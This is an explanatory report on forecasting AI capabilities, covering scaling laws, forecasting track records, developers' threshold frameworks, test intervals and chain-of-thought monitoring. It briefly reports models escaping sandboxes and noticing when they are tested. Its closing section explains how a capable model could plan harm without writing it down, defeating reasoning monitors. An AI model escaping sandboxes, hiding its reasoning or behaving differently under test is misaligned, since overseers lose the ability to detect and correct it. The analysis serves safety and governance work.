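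Induction heads meet this standard fairly well, since one short rule describes what they do for any pair of tokens. Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because Carlini and colleagues describe what it can do but not how. Krakauer and colleagues would also want to know whether simpler models lacked the ability, and the two exploits by Opus 4.6 suggest that they did not lack it entirely.

None of this makes any difference to the owner of a hacked computer, but it matters more to someone trying to predict what the model will do next. A model that has learned a general way of reasoning about memory errors will probably find them in software it has never seen, while one that relies on many remembered cases may not. The strict notion is a poor guide to how dangerous an ability is today, but it could help a designer judge how far the ability will extend to new cases.

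### Sudden, new and unpredictable

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it came suddenly, that smaller models didn't have it, or that nobody could have predicted it. These often go together, but they don't have to.

A sudden change can be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 30 small transformers with the same design, which gained induction at different points in training. The attention head that records the previous token forms first, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the networks gained induction. This typically gave 975 steps' warning, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

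The warning sign was less reliable in another setting. The researchers invented a language in which recording the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked ten networks from gaining the full ability. The simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten, while a rule that also checked how the parts fitted together gave none. With either rule, the method works only when researchers already know the mechanism behind an ability, and so far they have tried it only on small models.

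Performance may also improve suddenly without any change to the model. When people discovered chain-of-thought prompting, they elicited an ability that large models already had. An ability can instead grow slowly over several generations of models and still surprise developers because none of them thought to test for it.

By these distinctions, Mythos Preview's skill was sudden when judged by complete exploits, but only partly new. Forecasters could have predicted the kind of skill, though apparently not its strength. They have less evidence for predicting which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Partial credit can't help until someone names a task, because nobody can divide an unnamed task into steps.

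Wei and colleagues argued that the next abilities to emerge will most likely be in tasks that every current model fails. In 2022 they listed dozens of these tasks, including playing chess and difficult mathematics. They didn't predict when models would succeed, and the list couldn't include tasks that nobody had thought of. But a developer can keep running such tests while every model fails them. OpenAI did this with open problems in mathematics for more than a year, so its researchers noticed at once when a model began to solve them.

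## How well have forecasts of AI capabilities performed?

OpenAI did not say in advance when its models would begin to solve open mathematical problems. But it made numerical forecasts for an earlier model, as others have done, and enough of these forecasts can now be checked to judge them. Forecasts of a model's loss have been the most accurate. Forecasts of its score on a particular test have been less accurate, and panels of people have missed some of the largest changes.

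### Forecasting the loss

As developers spend more computing power on training, a model's loss usually falls along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

*C* is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict every next token. The avoidable loss, which is the loss above *E*, equals *a* when *C* is 1, and *b* determines how quickly it shrinks as compute increases. Both *a* and *b* are positive. If *b* is 0.1, ten times as much compute leaves 79% of the avoidable loss, and 10,000 times as much leaves 40%. To make a forecast, researchers train some small models, choose the values of *E*, *a* and *b* that best fit the models' losses, and calculate the loss for a larger *C*.

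OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. The company fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the curve. The report shows this in a graph but doesn't give the fitted constants, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Companies also have little reason to publish forecasts that missed. Even so, the forecast is impressive given how much less compute the earlier models had used.

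It is especially impressive because small models reveal little about the floor *E*. Here are two invented curves, one with a floor of 1 and one with no floor at all:

| Compute | $1 + 1.5C^{-0.1}$ | $2.48C^{-0.054}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

A researcher whose largest run used 100 units of compute could hardly tell them apart, because they differ by less than 1% up to that point. With 10,000 times more compute, they differ by 0.2.

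Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran into this problem with real models. They fitted the curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and it correctly predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. But when they repeated the fit with different samples of 128 training runs, the estimated floors varied widely, so the curves diverged at larger sizes. They also compared two transformer designs, and the fits predicted that one would overtake the other at untested sizes if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

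They also found a reason why earlier researchers had often failed to see a regular curve in small models. Small models are very sensitive to the settings engineers choose before training, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. The curve was not visible when only four combinations of settings were tried per model size, but it was accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. Trying hundreds of combinations is feasible with small models, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

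A loss forecast helps a designer only if it can be used to predict a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues assume, in line with Du and colleagues' results, that loss determines ability as long as the training data stays the same, but they warn that this fails when the data changes. Developers often change their data, so a company could forecast its next model's loss correctly and still be wrong about what the model can do.

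### A coding test

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in the programming language Python, and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The quantity it extrapolated was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, which followed the formula

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

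The left side is an average over a set of problems *P*, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. With natural logarithms, a pass rate of 1% counts as 4.6, 10% as 2.3 and 50% as 0.7. Improving from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as improving from 1% to 10%. An ordinary test that allows one attempt per problem would barely register either change.

OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

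This forecast succeeded, though under favourable conditions. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it needs problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. If GPT-4 had gained an entirely new programming skill, that skill would have shown up among the problems OpenAI left out.

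The report also describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model is given a description of a bet and its outcome, and must judge whether taking the bet was a good decision. If someone won a bet that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, the right answer is no, because such a bet loses $89.50 on average. Larger models had increasingly given the wrong answer, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task, but anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

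### The wrong answers matter too

Multiple-choice tests look as though they should be easy to forecast, since the model only has to pick from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found out why they are not. They took five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

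1. The model gives some probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. The scorer divides this by the total probability of the options on the list.
3. The model gets the mark if the right answer has the largest share.

They then measured how closely each quantity followed training compute for each question. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability in step 1 had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after step 2 and fell further after step 3.

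Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only other option 1%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but its share of the total for the listed options has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too, because they change with the probability of the right one in fairly regular ways. A finer measure doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the Brier score was about as hard to predict as the shares from which it is calculated.

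All their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and a weak correlation on single questions doesn't rule out a good forecast of the average score over thousands of them. But their explanation doesn't depend on model size, and it applies to any test where a model has to pick one answer over a few plausible alternatives.

### Two tasks in five

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a smooth curve connects loss with test scores. Scores improved predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, the scores were very noisy, had no trend, got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped.

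The results also depended on seemingly minor details. Two research groups tested their models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. One group's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve, perhaps because the groups used different numbers of answer options. On another test, a group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. For one set of conversational questions, which training data seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code.

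The 39% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of language models. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing results, and they say that better methods may make more tasks predictable. The earlier study had also found that the average over many tasks was easier to predict than individual tasks, as one would expect if the errors are partly independent. If each of 46 forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors were fully independent, the average would typically be off by only about 1.5 points. A company can therefore predict its next model's overall performance quite well but be much less sure whether the model will pass a specific test for dangerous knowledge.

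### Looking for early signs

A forecaster faces the hardest version of the problem when every existing model scores no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to get a signal even then. Fine-tuning is additional training on examples of one task, and it lets a weaker model do the task than would otherwise manage it. Their method has four steps:

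1. Take several saved versions of a small model, all of which fail the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each version on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples *D*, find the loss *L\** at which models begin to beat chance. With more examples, weaker models succeed, so *L\** is higher.
4. Fit a curve to these points and follow it back to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

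The curve that worked best was

$$L^*(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where *k*, *α* and *c* are fitted constants. Using only versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, the team predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. When they used only weaker versions, they could still predict success 4.3 times as much compute in advance on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and 3.9 times on maths word problems. On the other two benchmarks it was about twice.

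The compute used to train the leading models grew four- or fivefold a year in the early 2020s, so a factor of four gave roughly a year's warning. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a hard programming benchmark that Meta's Llama 2 models failed. They predicted success once the loss fell 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters, and calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 in loss could therefore mean being wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two or more. Nobody has trained that larger model on the same data, so the prediction remains untested. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

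*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a way to get an early signal of a model's later performance without fine-tuning. The researchers give a model an expert's written solution and check how highly the model ranked each token the expert used next. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the tokens in the crucial steps highly. The researchers fitted curves to early versions of one model with 7 billion parameters, then forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

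However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. It did better on average mainly because it avoided very large errors. Its worst error was 7 points, while each older method had at least one error of about 13. The benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and nobody has yet shown that the method can forecast scores on hard reasoning problems or long tasks for agents.

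Gunner Levi Howe's July 2026 preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, in which one attention head was an early sign of induction, went furthest in treating early warnings as forecasts that could fail. Howe used that result to fix a rule that predicted a 300-step window in which the new ability would appear. He then trained 20 networks in two setups he had not used to develop the rule, and the ability appeared within the window in 19 of them.

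He then found that his rule failed when he halved the size of the training adjustments, because the gap between the warning and the ability more than doubled. The proportion stayed roughly constant, with the warning coming about 84% of the way to the ability. A network that gained the ability at step 7,000 would typically have shown the warning near step 5,900. A rule based on this proportion was right in all five runs of a further test.

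Howe is the study's only author. He used two-layer networks and one consumer graphics card, and he kept the public record of his advance predictions himself. He also acknowledges that a large company has just one training run to watch, with no comparison runs in which the ability can't form. The study is therefore best read as a demonstration of how to test a warning system, not as evidence that anyone has one for a commercial model.

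### What a training budget can buy

All these methods follow a single model or a family of similar ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at thousands of models that different people had trained and adapted in different ways. They asked what score a developer could hope to reach, after good post-training, with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark they drew an S-shaped line above which only 2% of models should fall:

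$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{M}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

*z* is the logarithm of the compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the line, *M* is how far the line can rise above *y*₀, and *a* and *β* determine where and how steeply the line rises.

The team fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, no more than about 4% of new models scored above the line, compared with the intended 2%. That is fairly good, but a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 percentage points across all six benchmarks, and the S-shaped line reduced it to 2.2. The team also checked new models only within the range of compute that older ones had covered, so the result doesn't show what a larger model will do.

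Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark kept rising, from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Base models already scored close to the best attainable score on the knowledge test but far below it in mathematics, so much of the progress in mathematics probably came from better post-training. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers would use could not have predicted that progress without also predicting the improvements in post-training.

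### A contest on mathematics problems

MATH had already embarrassed forecasters once. The benchmark consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, in which people predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The first results were:

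| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was about 7%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43, to about 50%. They hadn't expected it to reach 52% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, and wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He drew lessons for predicting later progress in a talk on the result, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022).

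Weaknesses in the contest account for part of the error. For each benchmark, it offered $5,000 to some 60 or 70 people, or roughly $75 each for four years of forecasts. The site also limited how uncertain a forecast could be. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

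A better explanation, suggested by another comment, is that when people made their forecasts, the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chains of thought and without taking the most common of many answers. Google's winning system used both methods and had extra training on mathematical text. This illustrates Popper's point about new knowledge, because the trend up to 2021 did not reflect methods that researchers had yet to work out. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress.

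In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting other subjects. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of almost four, and suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't make up for unfamiliarity with AI. A single result can't show that the 8.6% forecast was wrong, since events given that probability should happen about one time in 12.

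Forecasts from more recent panels have also been too low. The institute forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and a model later scored 33%. In 2026 the institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

### Trends that speed up

Another way to forecast capabilities, instead of asking people, is to extrapolate from past trends. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, newer models had exceeded the trend implied by that estimate too.

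The difference between the two estimates grows quickly. A doubling time of eight months means tasks 2.8 times as long after one year and 8 times as long after two. A doubling time of 4.7 months means tasks 5.9 times as long after one year and 34 times as long after two. Someone planning computer defences with the first figure would have been about a year late by the end of the second year. The trend was still a better guide than assuming that nothing would change, and its direction was right every time. But within months the institute had to revise the rate, which is what a planner most needs to know.

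*Hurtling through 2026*, from the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, grades predictions its author made in mid-January and records a similar experience with software tasks. By early March, the forecast for the length of task that models would complete half the time already looked too conservative. The author also predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. In the summer the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous. A forecast stated in words can be hard to grade even when everyone agrees on what has happened.

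Broad averages have been steadier. Around the beginning of 2026, the best model scored 154 on an index that combines 37 benchmarks, and the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. One forecaster therefore predicted 169 for 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. Adding a year's growth worked well, probably because an average over many tasks is easier to predict than any one of them.

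### Progress slower than forecast

Not every forecast was too cautious. In Steinhardt's contest, models did worse than forecast on altered images, which test whether they can resist deliberate deception. If that result is typical, AI systems could gain abilities sooner than developers expect, while the robustness developers are counting on takes longer than expected. But this is only one benchmark, and fewer researchers may have been working on it.

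The most prominent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes month by month how companies automate AI research and reach superhuman systems by the end of 2027. It also predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the middle of 2025. The best standard scores that summer were about 75%, and no model had reached 85% by the end of the year.

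A self-assessment in early 2026 found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, developments the scenario places two years ahead would take a little over three. This error matters for plans that depend on the year, but it is much smaller than the error in the MATH forecast, where progress was about seven times as fast as expected. The assessment covered only 2025. Because the scenario assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research, a slow first year doesn't settle whether its later part is right.

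These forecasts erred in different directions, so one can't simply correct for a shared bias. The contest forecasters extended a trend from models that used older methods, and models that used new methods outperformed their forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would speed up sooner than it did. People who hear only about the surprises may also get a distorted picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which grades a public survey, says that AI papers constantly call progress fast, but that few people say exactly how fast it was or whether anyone predicted it.

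### Someone has to name the task

Each of these methods requires preparation that is possible only for an ability someone has already thought of. Snell and colleagues' method requires examples for fine-tuning. The method based on expert solutions requires an expert who can write them, and Howe's requires someone to have discovered how the ability forms inside a network. A panel needs a question whose answer people can check later.

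Forecasts of loss and of broad indexes seem to escape this requirement, but, like Pachocki's, they leave out which abilities will improve.

A test can be worth writing even if it seems premature. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do, and Steinhardt had worried about that himself. But without the benchmark, nobody could have made the forecast or found out how wrong it was.

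The contest's choice of questions also limited what anyone could learn from it. Its four benchmarks covered competition mathematics, exams, videos and altered images. Even exact predictions of every score would not have forecast that over a hundred million people would be using chatbots within two years of the contest's opening, or that models would be breaking into web browsers by 2026.

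## What can partial foresight guide in design?

Developers have to decide how to build, test and release an AI system without foreseeing every ability it may turn out to have. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar difficulty with technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had already built their cities around cars when they came to understand smog and traffic jams.

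Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong about something, and to prefer options that let them discover a mistake quickly, limit the damage in the meantime and correct it easily. A designer who follows this advice still mainly needs to predict which choices will be hard to reverse, which is usually much easier than predicting a future ability.

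### Choices that are hard to reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but it cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them. Uncertainty about what a model can do is therefore a reason to delay publishing its weights, whatever the unknown ability turns out to be. Waiting has a drawback, since outsiders who can inspect a model may find flaws its developer missed, but the developer can still publish later.

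Several other decisions also make sense for a wide range of possible systems:

- giving an agent only the files, accounts and network connections its job requires
- recording what it does in a place it can't alter
- releasing a model to a small group before everyone else
- keeping time and money in reserve for tests that nobody has planned yet

These measures concern what a system can reach and do, so they don't depend on whether it has a workspace, a separate world model or some mechanism nobody has described. They still rely on assumptions about its abilities. A sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, works only if the model can't get out, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions incidents in which models from OpenAI and other leading companies escaped their sandboxes. Designers therefore have to test the barrier as well as the model.

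### If-then commitments

Developers can also make part of their response conditional on what a model can do. An if-then commitment, a term Holden Karnofsky popularised in 2024, has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before we release it". To set X, known as a capability threshold, the developer has to foresee which ability will matter and at what level. It doesn't have to predict when or how a model will gain that ability, because it tests each new model and acts on the result.

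OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this to three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. OpenAI tracks an ability in this way only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
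4. Nobody could cause that harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could stop it from following.

The second condition means that OpenAI must foresee both a danger and a way to measure it. OpenAI puts dangers it can't yet measure well on a separate research list, which includes a model's ability to carry out long operations without human direction.

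OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each ability it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI described safeguards for High models and promised to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

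The Critical threshold became relevant about 16 months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests and expert judgement, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which also describes the stronger safeguards, confirmed this on 1 September. So the company had foreseen the right kind of ability and had an agreed name for it when it arrived, but it had not published in advance what it would do. It may have prepared the safeguards privately, but outsiders couldn't judge them until they were needed. By then, as Axios reports, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

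The wording of a threshold can also leave room for dispute. Fortune (2026) describes a disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. Some abilities are dangerous mainly in combination, so threshold writers have to foresee the combinations too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, adds that OpenAI says little about how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the promise to have one doesn't commit it to much.

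Anthropic has moved towards specifying less in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make new ones
- having enough access, autonomy and skill at deception to carry out sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe
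- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model passes a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't prescribe exact tests or safeguards. Earlier versions of its policy were more specific, but the company dropped those details as they went out of date. In 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching that level. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

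The new approach needs less foresight but makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept its word. Anthropic admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. Its commitment to delay is also weaker than it used to be, for a reason unrelated to forecasting. Anthropic thinks that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development, so it commits to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

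Even defining an ability precisely has been difficult. A model passes Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. "Doubles" could mean several things. Suppose the combined gains from computing power and better methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress and multiply effective scale by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic, which says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July.

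The table of thresholds also has no row for breaking into software, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The restriction shows that a developer can be cautious without a threshold, but without one, outsiders were relying on the company's judgement rather than on a promise.

Both companies have adopted a sensible rule under which uncertainty about a model's capabilities leads to more precautions instead of fewer. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out that a model had passed an earlier version of the research threshold had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had passed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary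 of how it meets various AI laws, the company has treated models as having passed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

### Dates for the European Union

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025, asks developers to forecast when their models will reach a higher tier of risk, a forecast that an if-then commitment can leave out. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a developer must define tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each. It must also estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a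 range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

Developers have been better at predicting which known abilities will improve than at predicting how fast, so many of these dates will probably be wrong. The duty to estimate them may still be useful, because a company that expects to reach a tier within six months can't easily justify having no plan for it, and regulators can later compare its estimates with what happened. The code also requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and a safety margin for improvements after testing.

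Tiers are easiest to define where good tests exist. In its summary, OpenAI sets out three tiers for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and says it is still at an early stage in assessing models' ability to manipulate people. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts and tools may bring out more.

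### How much room to leave between tests

A developer that tests only occasionally has to act before a model reaches the threshold, because ability can grow between tests. If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

If ability doubles every four months and is tested every six, it grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, between tests. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability as the length of task a model completes half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which gives a factor of about 4.1 over six months. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute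 and Anthropic were close to four months.

| Time the margin must cover | Growth if ability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| three months between tests | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| six months between tests | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| six months between tests, then three to build safeguards | 4.8 | 8.4 |

Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and a developer tests its models every six months. The developer should start to act when its models can complete tasks of about 14 hours if the task length they can handle doubles every four months, or just under 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days. If building the safeguards takes another three months, those figures fall to about 8 and 5 hours. The developer should act earlier still if its tests tend to understate what models can do.

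In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model write out its reasoning. Doubling the interval squares the factor by which ability grows between tests, but a more thorough test can make up for this. If ability doubles every three months, a test that misses half of it every three months is no better than a good test every six, because in both cases the model can reach four times its measured ability before the next test. Anthropic now also analyses a model's risks separately when the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, without waiting for the next scheduled report.

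Anthropic once required a fixed sixfold margin in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In 2024 it replaced this with rough estimates, because the science of testing couldn't support confident predictions about how large the margin should be. It thought the risk was small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that precise predictions might become necessary.

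The calculation also assumes steady growth. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the number of working Firefox exploits in Anthropic's experiment rose about ninetyfold, far more than any margin in the table. And because a margin multiplies a measurement, it leaves no room for growth when a model scores zero or when nobody has tested the ability.

### Abilities that nobody tests

Dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed by developers, both during development and after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem". Training may produce an ability that smaller models lacked. After release, users may get the model to do things it couldn't do in the developer's tests by finding new prompts, connecting it to tools or training it further. The paper therefore recommends that developers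 assess risks thoroughly before release, let outside experts examine the model, and keep watching for new information about its abilities afterwards.

More testing can't fully solve the problem. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, explains that one success proves a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. The article gives the example of testing whether a model ever lies by trying 100 scenarios. A model that lies in 3% of such scenarios has a chance of $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, of passing all 100. If a million people then use it once each in similar situations, it will lie to about 30,000 of them. The calculation doesn't apply if they use it in situations unlike those in the test.

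CFG concludes that policies like Anthropic's, which rely on testing for specific abilities, are not enough by themselves. It proposes adding measures such as making developers legally liable for harm, controlling the hardware, or doing risky research in secure laboratories under international supervision. Liability requires no foresight from the regulator, because a law can make the developer pay for kinds of harm that nobody had imagined. This gives the developer a reason to look for them. However, no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability works best for harms small enough to compensate.

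### Relying on written reasoning

Some safeguards depend on a feature of a model's cognition. The best-known example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the first one's written reasoning and looks for signs of misconduct. This works if the first model has to write down its reasoning to do something seriously harmful, and if the second model can understand what it writes.

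Designers didn't plan for models to reason in ordinary language. Models learned to do this from human text, and later training can change how they do it. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several companies and institutes called monitoring this reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable. Two months later, Pachocki wrote in his essay for OpenAI that he expected the main methods of checking models for misalignment to deteriorate further, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

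The safeguard depends on the assumption that, roughly, no model can plan serious harm without writing the plan down. This may be true of a model that can reason for only a few steps without writing. A more capable model may be able to work out the whole plan without writing, so the assumption can become false just when the model becomes more dangerous.

Monitoring written reasoning was still worth doing, because it took few resources and caught things that other methods would have missed. But relying on it alone is dangerous. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misconduct and a separate check on the model's actions catches 80%. If their failures are independent, 1% of misconduct gets past both. If the monitor's rate falls to 50%, 10% gets past both, while a company that had only the monitor would miss half.

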